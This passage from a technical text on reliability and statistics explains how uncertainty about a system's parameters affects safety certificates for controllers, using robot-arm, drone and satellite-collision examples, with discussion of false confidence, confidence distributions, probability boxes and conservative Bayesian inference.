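A *nested constraint* places one probability inside another:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{q(\theta) \le \epsilon_1\} \ge 1-\epsilon_2.$$

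If the distribution over $\theta$ is the owner's posterior, $\epsilon_1$ limits how often the arm fails, and $\epsilon_2$ limits the owner's credence that this arm's failure rate exceeds $\epsilon_1$. The pooled constraint limits the owner's credence that the next run will fail.

That credence need not match the failure rate of any possible arm. Keller, Parent and Pasanisi (2010), in *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis*, point out that such a number mixes the randomness in each run with the analyst's ignorance of the parameter, so it does not describe a physical process.

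### From a pooled bound to a nested one

The nested constraint is closer to what an owner needs, but it is hard to optimize directly, because computing $q(\theta)$ for every design and every candidate system is usually intractable. Micheli and Lygeros (2022), in *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics*, show that an ordinary scenario program is enough. Their setting is model predictive control, in which a computer uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The system is linear,

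$$x_{k+1} = A(\theta)\,x_k + B(\theta)\,u_k + w_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the control input, and nobody knows the matrices $A$ and $B$ exactly.

Their proof relies on Markov's inequality. Candidate systems with failure rates above $\epsilon_1$ contribute at least $\epsilon_1$ times their share of the probability to the average failure rate, and the other systems can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

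$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[q(\theta)] \ge \epsilon_1\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{q(\theta)>\epsilon_1\}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Pr\nolimits_\theta\{q(\theta)>\epsilon_1\} \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta[q(\theta)]}{\epsilon_1}.$$

If the pooled probability is at most $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$, the right-hand side is at most $\epsilon_2$, so the nested constraint holds. The engineer can therefore draw pairs $(\theta, w)$, find a design that works on all of them, and apply the usual binomial bound with $\epsilon_1\epsilon_2$ as the violation level. For $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.3$, this level is 0.03.

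The inequality also shows that a pooled failure probability does not determine how failures are spread across the candidate systems. A pooled probability of 3 percent could mean that 30 percent of the systems fail in 10 percent of their runs while the rest never fail, that 3 percent of the systems fail every time, or that every system fails in 3 percent of its runs.

The limit is also stricter than necessary because Markov's inequality is generally loose, as Micheli and Lygeros acknowledge. If all candidate systems had the same failure rate, the nested constraint would allow a rate of 10 percent, but the pooled constraint would allow only 3 percent. A design can satisfy the nested constraint with a pooled probability as high as $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, if 30 percent of the systems always fail and the others fail in 10 percent of their runs. An engineer who can't accept that would need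 a smaller $\epsilon_2$.

Engineers can reduce the number of systems they need to draw by simulating several disturbances on each one. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) groups disturbances in this way, with sampled states in place of sampled systems, and also separates the two layers with Markov's inequality. For the arm, let $V_M$ be the probability that at least one of $M$ parcels makes a randomly drawn arm fail. An arm with a failure rate above $\epsilon_1$ fails at least once with probability above $1-(1-\epsilon_1)^M$, so

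$$\Pr\nolimits_\theta\{q(\theta)>\epsilon_1\} \le \frac{V_M}{1-(1-\epsilon_1)^M}.$$

To test a fixed controller at $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.3$ and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the engineer needs 378 arms with one parcel each, or 38 arms with 20 parcels each. The second test takes 760 simulations instead of 378, but it can be faster if drawing a system is the slow part, as in the tomato study.

### A model estimated from fifty measurements

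Micheli and Lygeros tried their method on a simulated system with two state variables. The controller must keep the first variable above 0.5 and the second above 0 for five steps. The first variable starts at 0.6 and, without control, would drop below 0.5 after two steps. The engineer has to estimate the system's six unknown coefficients from 50 measured transitions.

One way to use these data is to fit a single model by least squares, treat it as correct and sample only the disturbances. With 26 decision variables and $\beta = 10^{-5}$, this takes 523 scenarios for a violation level of 0.1. The other way also samples the dynamics, and needs 1,776 scenarios for $\epsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.3$. The paper compares the two methods across 400 independent data sets and measures each resulting design's failure rate in 1,000 simulated runs of the true system.

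For about 12 percent of the datasets, the least-squares design failed in more than 10 percent of runs. Unlucky draws of the disturbances can't explain this. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, the expected number of false certificates in 400 repetitions is at most 0.004, but there were about 48. The certificates were correct for the estimated model, which differed from the true system. Micheli and Lygeros conclude that adding scenarios can't solve this problem, because the additional disturbances would still act on the wrong model.

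Sampling the dynamics led to lower failure rates. Part of the improvement may come from the larger number of scenarios, since a design that has to work on 1,776 disturbance sequences is more cautious than one that has to work on 523. A second comparison gave both methods the same number of scenarios, from 64 to 2,048, and let the controller replan over ten steps. The method with sampled dynamics still violated the constraints less often. Violations also became rarer as the number of scenarios grew, but the control cost rose. Extra scenarios can therefore provide some margin against a wrong model, but adding them doesn't establish whether that margin is large enough.

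The 12 percent is a share of datasets from one true system, whereas $\epsilon_2$ limits a share of candidate systems given one dataset. Even if the two shares were comparable, 12 percent would be within the 30 percent that $\epsilon_2$ allows. The experiment shows that ignoring model error can break a 10 percent limit, but it doesn't test whether $\epsilon_2$ has the right value for the real system.

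### What the bootstrap samples stand for

The theorem applies to any distribution over $\theta$ from which the engineer can draw independent samples. In the experiment, the samples came from a *bootstrap*. For each scenario, the computer drew 50 transitions at random, with replacement, from the 50 measured ones and fitted a model to them by least squares. Each new dataset repeated some transitions and omitted about 36 percent of the original ones on average, so the fitted models differed.

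The spread of models refitted to bootstrap samples approximates how much the estimate would vary if the engineer collected new data. The certificate limits the share of these models with a failure rate above 10 percent to 30 percent. The true system is not one of the refitted models, and no prior went into them, so the 30 percent is not a frequency for the real system, and it is not necessarily anyone's credence that the system's failure rate exceeds 10 percent.

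With plenty of data, the difference may be small in practice. Keller and colleagues compare the distribution of an estimate over repeated datasets with the posterior after one dataset. Under mild conditions, both approach a normal distribution with the same spread, whatever the prior. An owner could then use the bootstrap distribution as an approximate posterior. But Keller and colleagues insist that the two have "fundamentally different meanings", and they note that industrial studies often have too few observations to justify the approximation. Whether fifty transitions are enough for six coefficients depends on how informative the transitions are.

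A frequentist reading would also need a separate argument. The refitted models all centre on the original estimate, so if that estimate is far off, most of them will be too. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the design exceeds its limit on the true system for at most 30 percent of datasets, for the same reason that sampling a confidence set did not limit the error rate.

The samples of the disturbance raise another difficulty. If the engineer doesn't know its distribution, Micheli and Lygeros reconstruct it from recorded runs. For each sampled model, they compute the disturbance that would explain the recorded motion,

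$$w_k = x_{k+1} - A(\theta)\,x_k - B(\theta)\,u_k.$$

Suppose the true system is $x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + w_k$ and a sampled model has 0.8 in place of 0.9. In records where $x_k$ is near 0.5, the reconstructed disturbance will be about 0.05 too high, which compensates for the error in the model. The sampled model then predicts well near 0.5, but its predictions are about 0.05 too low if the new controller keeps the state near 1.

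This reconstruction needs a separate recorded run for each scenario, which means 1,776 runs of five steps each, or 8,880 transitions. An engineer who had all these runs but only 50 transitions for identification would do better to set some of the runs aside to estimate the coefficients. If the runs vary enough, this would make the sampled models much more alike.

### Environments known only from trajectories

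The distribution over systems and the randomness within each run can both be unknown. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) consider a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The day's weather determines the drone's environment, and random gusts still affect each flight. A *policy* is the rule that chooses the drone's actions, and $J(\theta)$ is the probability that the policy succeeds in environment $\theta$. The engineer can sample environments, for example by flying the drone on different days, but doesn't know their distribution and can learn about each one only by observing flights.

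Schnitzer and colleagues use half of the sampled environments to train a policy and the other half to verify it. For each of the $N$ verification environments, they count how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. From these counts they compute an interval for every transition probability, so that with probability at least $1-\gamma$ all the intervals contain the true values. A solver then finds the policy's lowest possible success probability over all values in the intervals, which gives a lower bound on $J(\theta_i)$ for environment $i$. The lowest of the $N$ bounds is the certified performance $\tilde J$.

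A standard scenario theorem would limit the probability that a new environment has $J(\theta) < \tilde J$ if the engineer knew the sampled performances exactly. Here the engineer has only lower bounds on them, and some of these may be wrong. If the engineer had to rely on all of them, with $N = 300$ and $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 3 percent, more than the 1 percent total error that Schnitzer and colleagues allow.

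They therefore rely on only $K$ of the $N$ bounds, without needing to know which ones. Let $p$ be the probability that more than $N-K$ bounds are wrong, and let $\eta$ be the total error the engineer accepts. The violation level $\epsilon$ then solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-K}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} = \eta - p.$$

Part of the error $\eta$ is $p$, which covers bad estimates within the sampled environments, and the rest covers an unrepresentative sample of environments. If the engineer allows for two wrong bounds out of 300, $p$ is about 4 in a million. The violation level is then about 2.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if all the performances were known exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues report 2.7 percent.

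In the drone example, the policy's success probability was at least 71.1 percent in every verification environment, and the method certified 71.0 percent. The policy fell below the certified level in 0.3 percent of 1,000 new environments. That agrees with the rule that a new environment is the worst of 301 with probability 1/301, or about 0.33 percent. The close match between certified and actual performance required up to a million simulated flights in each environment, far more than anyone could make with a real drone.

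Because this method bounds the success probability separately in each environment, it doesn't need Markov's inequality. Its result, written as a nested constraint, has $\epsilon_1 = 0.29$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.027$. To get the same result from a pooled bound, an engineer would have to show that the average failure rate is below 0.8 percent, which would rule out many policies that satisfy the nested constraint.

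If the weather on each day is an independent draw from the same distribution, $\epsilon_2$ limits the long-run share of days on which the policy performs worse than certified. A drone that always flies in one unchanging environment never gets a new draw. Its owner can still compute the intervals from flights in that environment and use them as a confidence set. The lower bound on $J(\theta^*)$ then holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$ whatever $\theta^*$ is, even for a policy chosen with the same data.

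### Reporting a failure-rate curve

Li and colleagues argue that under incomplete knowledge a single crisp number can't properly describe a failure probability. An owner who has a posterior can report a curve instead. For each failure rate $r$, the curve gives the credence that the real system fails more often than that:

$$G(r) = \Pr\{q(\theta^*) > r \mid D\}.$$

A nested constraint requires the point $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2)$ to lie on or above the curve, which means $G(\epsilon_1) \le \epsilon_2$. The pooled probability is the area under the curve, $\int_0^1 G(r)\,\mathrm{d}r$. The table gives values of $G$ for three states of knowledge with the same pooled probability of 3 percent, along with the upper bounds from Markov's inequality.

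| What the owner believes | Rate above 1% | Rate above 5% | Rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate fails in 3% of runs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% of candidates fail in 10% of runs, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 3% of candidates always fail, the rest never | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Markov limit from the pooled 3% | 100% | 60% | 15% |

Engineers often summarize such a curve by an upper percentile. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, treat the failure probability as a random quantity that depends on a fixed but unknown parameter. They note that engineers would typically want to control its upper percentiles. Keller and colleagues derive the right percentile from how bad each kind of error is. If underestimating the failure rate is 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best single figure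 is the 95th percentile. The pooled number is the best choice when the harm grows with the square of the error in either direction, and engineers who use it may not realize they are assuming this.

However, the 95th percentile can hide a serious risk. In the table, it is 3 percent in the first row and 10 percent in the second, but zero in the third, where the owner has a 3 percent credence that the system fails every time. This is a good reason to report the whole curve.

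An engineer can compute this curve with two loops, an outer one over the epistemic quantities and an inner one over the aleatory ones, as the PNNL analysts did in their study of cracking in welds. *Evaluation of failure probability under parameter epistemic uncertainty* compares this nested method with an "augmented" one that samples both together. The augmented method gives the pooled number directly. The nested method gives the curve, but it needs enough inner simulations to estimate each system's failure rate. Suppose that every candidate fails in 3 percent of runs and the engineer simulates 100 runs of each. About 8 percent of the candidates will then fail six or more times, so the estimated curve will show some systems with failure rates above 5 percent when there are none. Using a confidence limit for each system, as Schnitzer and colleagues do, prevents the engineer from mistaking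 this noise for a certified difference.

Schnitzer and colleagues also obtain several certified points on a curve of this type from the same sample. Ignoring the five environments with the lowest bounds lets them certify a higher success probability for the drone, but raises $\epsilon_2$ from 2.7 to 5.2 percent. Ignoring ten raises it to 7.5 percent. Each point holds with 99 percent confidence, so by the union bound all three hold at once with at least 97 percent confidence. To cover the entire curve, an engineer can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result on estimating distributions from samples. With 10,000 independent draws of $\theta$ and exact failure rates for each, every point on the estimated curve is within 2.7 percentage points of the true value, at $\beta = 10^{-6}$.

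Jyrkama and Pandey, in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*, argue that the output of two loops does not measure confidence in a failure probability. They consider the two loops useful for modelling parameter uncertainty and for sensitivity analysis, which they see as unrelated to that confidence. They are right about the pooled probability. Once the owner has fixed a posterior, the pooled probability is a single number, and a longer simulation can determine it as precisely as anyone likes. The spread of the curve describes what the owner believes about the real system's failure rate, not the error in the pooled probability.

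The curve also depends on the owner's credence, and a change of prior can move it. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, see little justification for modelling most epistemic uncertainty with random variables at all. They propose keeping the distribution of the disturbance, if it is known, and treating the distribution $\pi$ over $\theta$ only as a starting point. For any other distribution $\nu$ and any $c > 0$, they show that

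$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[q(\theta)] \le \frac{1}{c}\ln \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[e^{c\,q(\theta)}\right] + \frac{1}{c}R(\nu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The relative entropy $R$ measures how far $\nu$ departs from $\pi$ and is zero if they are the same. The engineer decides how large a departure to allow and then chooses the $c$ that gives the lowest limit. If $R$ can be at most 0.1, the pooled probability in the first row of the table stays at 3 percent. In the second row it can rise to 5.1 percent, and in the third to about 13 percent. The same mistake in the owner's credence can therefore raise the pooled probability much more for one curve than for another, even though both start at the same value. An owner with no distribution over $\theta$ can instead report the highest failure rate over a confidence set, together with the set's coverage.

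The curve also helps the owner decide what to do next. In the first row, measuring the arm's friction would be pointless, because all the candidates have the same failure rate and only a better controller could reduce it. In the third row, a single test run would show whether the arm always fails or never does. Agrell and Dahl developed their method for cases between these extremes, where experiments are expensive and the engineer has to choose the ones that will most reduce uncertainty about the failure probability.

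## False confidence and alternatives to a single probability

A posterior and any failure-rate curve derived from it describe the constant $\theta^*$ by a single probability distribution. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, object to this practice. Probabilities are *additive*, so the credences in a statement and its negation must sum to 1. If poor data give an owner little reason to believe that a controller will fail, additivity turns this lack of evidence into a strong belief that it will work. Balch and colleagues say that a method suffers from *false confidence* if it is nearly certain to give a high credence to particular false statements.

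### Two satellites on a collision course

Their main example is a close pass of two satellites. The true offset between the satellites at closest approach is a fixed two-dimensional vector $\xi$ in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. They collide if the length of $\xi$ is at most $R$, the sum of their radii. Tracking data give an estimate $y$ of $\xi$, in the simplest case with independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. With a flat prior, the posterior for $\xi$ is normal, centred at $y$, with the same $\sigma$. The computed collision probability is the posterior probability that the length of $\xi$ is at most $R$.

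This probability is highest when the estimate is exactly zero, so for any data

$$\Pr\{\|\xi\| \le R \mid y\} \le 1-e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

For $\sigma = 10R$ the limit is 0.5 percent. An operator with such data will always be at least 99.5 percent sure that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are on course to collide. Balch and colleagues consider errors of this size normal, because satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

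Suppose the estimated miss distance is $5R$. The computed collision probability is below 0.01 percent for $\sigma = R$, rises to 1.5 percent for $\sigma = 3.5R$, and then falls to 0.12 percent for $\sigma = 20R$. Specialists call this decline *probability dilution*. Taken literally, it means that worse tracking makes the satellites safer.

Operators know that these probabilities are small, so they set low alarm thresholds. A team at NASA treated a pass as high risk if the computed probability exceeded 0.00044. Balch and colleagues calculate that with this threshold the team would flag 91.2 percent of head-on collisions at $\sigma = 10R$, 64.8 percent at $\sigma = 20R$ and none once $\sigma$ exceeds about $34R$. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, $34R$ is an error of about 170 metres.

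The first two figures follow from a short calculation. When $\sigma$ is much larger than $R$, the computed probability is roughly its maximum multiplied by $e^{-\|y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. For a head-on collision, this factor is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated tracking. The chance of missing the collision is therefore about the threshold divided by the maximum. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, simulated 10,000 predictions of a head-on collision with $\sigma = 100$ metres and $R = 10$ metres. Two percent of them had a computed probability below the common threshold of $10^{-4}$, as this calculation predicts. Someone who read that threshold as a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a collision would underestimate that chance by a factor of 200.

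The same formula would be right if the uncertainty were aleatory. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide unless the operator fires a badly controlled thruster, which pushes one of them by a random amount in a random direction. A larger variance in the push does make a collision less likely, because the satellite tends to move farther off its collision course, whereas a larger tracking error affects only the estimate of the satellite's position.

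### The theorem and its proof

The false confidence theorem generalizes the example. Suppose that a method turns any data $D$ into a probability density over $\theta$, and that the density has a finite peak for almost all data. Then for every true value $\theta^*$ and all numbers $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta^*$ and for which

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\big\{\Pr(\theta \in A \mid D) \ge 1-\alpha\big\} \ge \gamma.$$

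The inner probability is a credence computed from one dataset, and the outer one is a frequency over repeated datasets from the same system. For example, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, there is a false statement whose credence is at least 95 percent for at least 99 percent of datasets.

To prove it, let $\eta$ be a height that the peak of the density stays below with probability at least $\gamma$, and let $A$ be everything outside a neighbourhood of $\theta^*$ with volume $\alpha/\eta$. Whenever the peak is below $\eta$, the credence in the neighbourhood is at most $\eta \times \alpha/\eta = \alpha$, so the credence in $A$ is at least $1-\alpha$. For example, a normal posterior with standard deviation 1 always has a peak of 0.399, so any interval of width 0.125 has a credence below 5 percent. Whatever the data, the posterior therefore gives more than 95 percent credence to the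 false statement that $\theta$ is more than 0.0625 away from $\theta^*$.

Stated this way, the result seems harmless, because nobody can name the set $A$ without knowing $\theta^*$, and nobody would expect one noisy measurement to identify such a narrow interval. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, admits that the existence of such sets is in a sense "obvious" and that statisticians have therefore largely not taken the theorem seriously. So he asks which statements are affected.

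Martin's partial answer concerns normal data with a flat prior. If the true value lies on the boundary of a convex set, such as a disc, the false statement that $\theta$ lies outside the set tends to receive too much credence. The region outside a disc contains the half-plane beyond the tangent line at the true value. Over repeated data, the credence in that half-plane is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, as it should be for a calibrated method. The region outside the disc is larger, so its credence is always higher. In the satellite problem with $\sigma = R$ and a true distance of exactly $R$, the credence in a miss is never below 60 percent.

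The shape of the failure set therefore matters for controllers too. If a controller fails whenever $\theta$ exceeds a limit, its failure set is a half-line, and a flat prior over the whole line causes no false confidence about it. A controller that fails only in a narrow band has a bounded failure set, as in the satellite example. Known limits on the parameter can reduce a half-line to such a band. If friction lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and the controller fails above 0.4996, the failure set is only 0.0004 wide. Suppose an owner starts with a flat prior over this range and measures the friction with a normal error of standard deviation 0.01. If $\theta^*$ is 0.4998, the controller fails, but in about three quarters of repeated measurements the owner will be at least 95 percent sure that it works.

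### A wider range can improve a certificate

A scenario certificate can show the same effect without any measurement. The earlier controller fails only when $\theta$ is between 0.49 and 0.51. If an engineer knows that $\theta^*$ lies in some interval of length 1 around this band, and samples $\theta$ uniformly from that interval, the violation probability is 2 percent. A less informed engineer, who can only give an interval of length 10, gets 0.2 percent.

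| Length of the sampled interval | Violation probability | Chance of passing 1,375 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 76% |

At $\epsilon = 0.01$, a certificate would be false for the first interval and true for the other two, even though the controller, the plant and the band are the same in every row. An engineer can thus improve the certificate by widening the interval to reflect more uncertainty, as long as the controller works in the added part.

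A worst-case proof doesn't have this defect. Enlarging the set of parameters can make the proof fail, but a controller that failed on the smaller set will still fail on the larger one. With sampling, enlarging the set can help a controller pass, because a fixed failure set then takes up a smaller fraction of the volume.

### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the satellite calculation but think that a frequentist distribution avoids the problem. For each possible true distance $\delta$, they compute the probability of an estimate at least as large as the observed one:

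$$C(\delta \mid y) = \Pr\nolimits_\delta\{\|Y\| \ge \|y\|\}.$$

This function rises to 1 as $\delta$ grows, so it looks like a cumulative distribution for the distance. Its value at the true distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across repeated datasets. A function with this property is called a *confidence distribution*.

They compared the two methods on satellites with $R = 2.00$ and a true distance of 1.99, which barely collide. As the noise increased, the flat-prior posterior probability of a miss rose. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95 percent confidence in only 5 percent of datasets, whatever the noise. For an estimated distance of 5.00 and $\sigma = 2.5$, it gave a collision 22 percent confidence, while the posterior gave it just under 5 percent.

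The 22 percent is not a credence. For the same data, the confidence distribution puts 13.5 percent on a distance of exactly zero, which nobody would believe. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, defend this point mass because correct coverage requires it. They also show that intervals with exactly 90 percent coverage can be empty. With $\sigma = 1$, their intervals are empty whenever the estimated distance is 0.32 or less. The procedure still has 90 percent coverage, but an operator who gets an empty interval can't be 90 percent sure that it contains the true distance.

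Martin, Balch and Ferson replied in 2021 that confidence distributions also risk false confidence, according to Lee and Lee. Lee and Lee answer that the theorem does not apply to this confidence distribution because it has a lump at zero. The confidence it assigns to the distance being below $R$, which is the statement that matters here, is calibrated. But the distribution has an ordinary density away from zero, so a short enough interval around a positive true distance will still receive little confidence.

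An engineer should therefore build the confidence distribution for the quantity that decides between success and failure. Suppose that the engineer measures $\theta^*$ with a normal error of standard deviation 1 and reads 1.5, and that the controller fails if $\theta^*$ is between 0.49 and 0.51. The usual confidence distribution for $\theta$ equals the flat-prior posterior and assigns 0.5 percent confidence to this band. A confidence distribution for the distance between $\theta$ and 0.5 assigns it 32 percent. Cunen and colleagues make the same point about satellites, where integrating the separate confidence distributions of the two coordinates reproduces the diluted posterior.

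### When a small credence is right

Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, see no paradox in dilution. The true collision probability is 0 or 1, depending on the unknown offset, and data quality does not affect it. The computed number estimates this value, so it can reasonably be small when the data are poor, rise as they improve, and finally approach 0 or 1. But they agree that the estimate is biased towards indicating safety, because noise tends to make the estimated distance larger than the true one.

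They also trace this behaviour to the flat prior. On an infinite plane, a flat prior gives any disc around the first satellite negligible weight compared with the rest of the plane, so it amounts to a belief that the second satellite will pass infinitely far away. Poor data do little to change this belief.

A Bayesian can reply that a collision is unlikely before anyone looks at the tracking data. If true offsets are spread evenly over an area much larger than the tracking error, about one in 200 passes with a head-on prediction and $\sigma = 10R$ will end in a collision, which matches the posterior probability. Balch and colleagues calculate their error rate over repeated tracking of one fixed collision course, so it doesn't depend on how rare collisions are.

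High credence in a miss also doesn't mean that the operator should do nothing. Elkantassi and Davison set out the decision in terms of losses. If an avoidance manoeuvre costs the same whether or not it proves necessary, the operator should act when

$$\Pr(\text{collision} \mid y) \ge \frac{\text{cost of a manoeuvre}}{\text{cost of a collision}}.$$

An operator who uses a threshold of $10^{-4}$ treats a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. At $\sigma = 10R$, this operator manoeuvres in response to a head-on prediction even though the credence in a miss is 99.5 percent.

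At $\sigma = 100R$ the computed probability can't exceed 0.005 percent, so an operator who acts only above a threshold of $10^{-4}$ (0.01 percent) never acts. The alternative is to act unless the data are strong evidence against a collision. Carpenter and colleagues measure this evidence by the P-value $e^{-\|y\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, the probability that a head-on collision would produce an estimated offset at least as large as the observed one. The table compares the two rules, both with the same threshold, for true offsets spread evenly over a large area.

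| Position error | Act when this is at least $10^{-4}$ | Collisions missed | Alarms per actual collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10R$ | Collision probability | 2% | about 780 |
| $10R$ | P-value | 0.01% | about 1,840 |
| $100R$ | Collision probability | 100% | none |
| $100R$ | P-value | 0.01% | about 184,000 |

With the assumed losses, 184,000 manoeuvres would cause the same total loss as 18 collisions, so ignoring such poor data leads to a smaller loss than reacting to them. An operator can usually collect more tracking data before deciding, as Balch and colleagues recommend for early predictions. Straub and colleagues measure the value of such information as the average improvement in the outcome when the decision-maker learns an uncertain quantity before choosing. Someone who sees only a collision probability of 0.005 percent can't tell whether it comes from a good measurement that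 shows a clear miss or a poor one that shows almost nothing.

In February 2009 the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided. Elkantassi and Davison calculate a collision probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ for this pass, which is below the usual threshold for action. Their P-value for a miss distance of 20 metres is between 0.001 and 0.007, depending on the approximation, so an operator applying the same threshold to it would have acted. The accident does not refute the Bayesian calculation, because passes with a collision probability of one in 90,000 should occasionally end in a collision. Carpenter and colleagues count dozens of close passes a day in low Earth orbit and only this one collision that was missed.

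They expect P-values to cause more false alarms and want them tested on a large database of past passes before anyone relies on them. In their own comparison, they made one artificial hit and one artificial miss from each of 19,317 real encounters. The P-value separated hits from misses better when the two were close together, and both measures did well when the two were far apart. But half of these cases were hits, whereas the prior chance of a hit in a typical real pass is about one in a million.

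The Bayesian reply is persuasive for satellites because operators can compare the prior with a long record of passes. Carpenter and colleagues tried this, but the typical miss distance they estimated was surprisingly small, possibly for numerical reasons. The owner of a one-off robot has no such record to check a flat prior against.

### Intervals and boxes of probabilities

Someone who can't defend one distribution can use a set of them and report the lowest and highest probabilities of failure they give. For the joint with a stiffness between 0.1 and 10, an engineer who considers uniform distributions over stiffness, its logarithm and its inverse equally acceptable would report a range from 1.0 to 50.5 percent.

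A *probability box* describes such a set by two curves. For each value $t$, the lower curve $\underline{F}(t)$ and the upper curve $\overline{F}(t)$ bound the probability that $\theta$ is at most $t$. If a controller fails when $\theta$ exceeds $t$, its probability of failure lies between $1-\overline{F}(t)$ and $1-\underline{F}(t)$. If it fails when $\theta$ is between $a$ and $b$, and both curves are continuous, the upper limit on its probability of failure is $\overline{F}(b)-\underline{F}(a)$.

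This upper limit doesn't shrink to zero as the band narrows. If the two curves are 0.1 apart at $\theta = 0.5$, some distribution in the box puts 10 percent of its probability at exactly 0.5, so the upper limit for a band around that point is at least 10 percent. Admitting more ignorance moves the curves further apart and can only widen the range of answers, which removes the anomaly of the widened interval.

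However, the answer from a set of distributions may be useless. If the engineer knows only that $\theta^*$ lies in an interval, the set contains every distribution on that interval. If the interval contains both good and bad values, as all three intervals in the table of widened ranges do, the probability of failure ranges from 0 to 1. A narrower range requires more information, such as a limit on how concentrated the distribution can be. Even then, the range may include the owner's threshold for action, in which case the owner needs another rule to decide. Kutej and Rass mention probability boxes as a tool for severe epistemic uncertainty, but leave them out of their main classification because their review focuses on methods in common operational use.

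### Beliefs from nested sets

Balch and colleagues prefer to give up additivity. They assign each statement a *belief*, which measures the evidence for it, and a *plausibility*, which measures the lack of evidence against it:

$$\mathrm{Pls}(A) = 1-\mathrm{Bel}(\text{not } A).$$

A statement and its negation can both have a belief of zero when the data are poor. To rule out false confidence, Balch and colleagues require that any false statement $A$ satisfy

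$$\Pr\nolimits_{\theta^*}\{\mathrm{Bel}(A) \ge 1-\alpha\} \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha.$$

The Martin–Liu validity criterion limits how often a false statement can receive high belief. A confidence set meets it if the owner assigns belief $1-\alpha$ to every statement that is true for all values in the set and zero to all other statements. A false statement can then receive belief only when the set misses $\theta^*$, which happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of repetitions.

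Nested confidence sets of every level give a more detailed output. Each value of $\theta$ receives a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the plausibility of a set is the highest plausibility of any value in it. Beliefs built from nested sets are called *consonant* and belong to possibility theory. For the reading of 1.5 and the failure band around 0.5, the output is a range from 0 (the belief in failure) to 32 percent (the plausibility of failure), whereas the posterior gave 0.5 percent.

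The next table shows the downside of this caution. The engineer takes one reading with a standard deviation of 1 and approves the controller if the measure of failure is at most 5 percent.

| True value $\theta^*$ | Controller | Approved by flat-prior posterior | Approved by plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fails | 100% | 5% |
| 1.5 | works | 100% | 17% |
| 2.5 | works | 100% | 51% |
| 4.5 | works | 100% | 98% |

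A band of width 0.02 can never have a credence above 0.8 percent, so the posterior approves every controller, including the bad one. The plausibility rule approves the bad controller in only 5 percent of repetitions, but it also rejects many good ones. Lee and Lee describe a related drawback, null belief, which they regard as a side effect of requiring validity for every possible false statement. They argue that it makes consonant beliefs perform worse than confidence distributions in decisions about satellites.

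De Angelis, Rocchetta, Gray and Ferson (2021) derived nested beliefs from scenario theory. Suppose a manufacturer measures the friction of 299 arms drawn independently from a production line. The largest value is 0.46 and the tenth largest is 0.42. With 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of arms have friction of at most 0.46. With the same confidence, at least about 94.8 percent have friction of at most 0.42. These shares serve as beliefs about the next arm. If the manufacturer uses only these two intervals, the belief that the next arm's friction is at most 0.45 is 94.8 percent, because the interval up to 0.42 is the largest one within that range. The statement that its friction exceeds 0.45 has a belief of zero and a plausibility of 5.2 percent. For all the beliefs to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the manufacturer must weaken each one somewhat.

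These beliefs concern a new draw from the distribution that produced the scenarios, here an arm that the manufacturer picks at random from the line. Giving up additivity does not connect computer-generated scenarios to $\theta^*$. The confidence-set version concerns $\theta^*$ because its data come from the real system.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian can also be cautious without leaving probability theory. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the owner states a few beliefs, finds the prior consistent with them that gives the highest posterior credence in failure, and reports that credence as a single number.

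Suppose that an owner is 90 percent sure that an arm never fails and has no opinion about the other 10 percent, and that the arm then completes 100 runs without a failure. If the remaining 10 percent is at a failure rate of $q$, the probability of failure on the next run is

$$\frac{0.1\,q\,(1-q)^{100}}{0.9+0.1\,(1-q)^{100}}.$$

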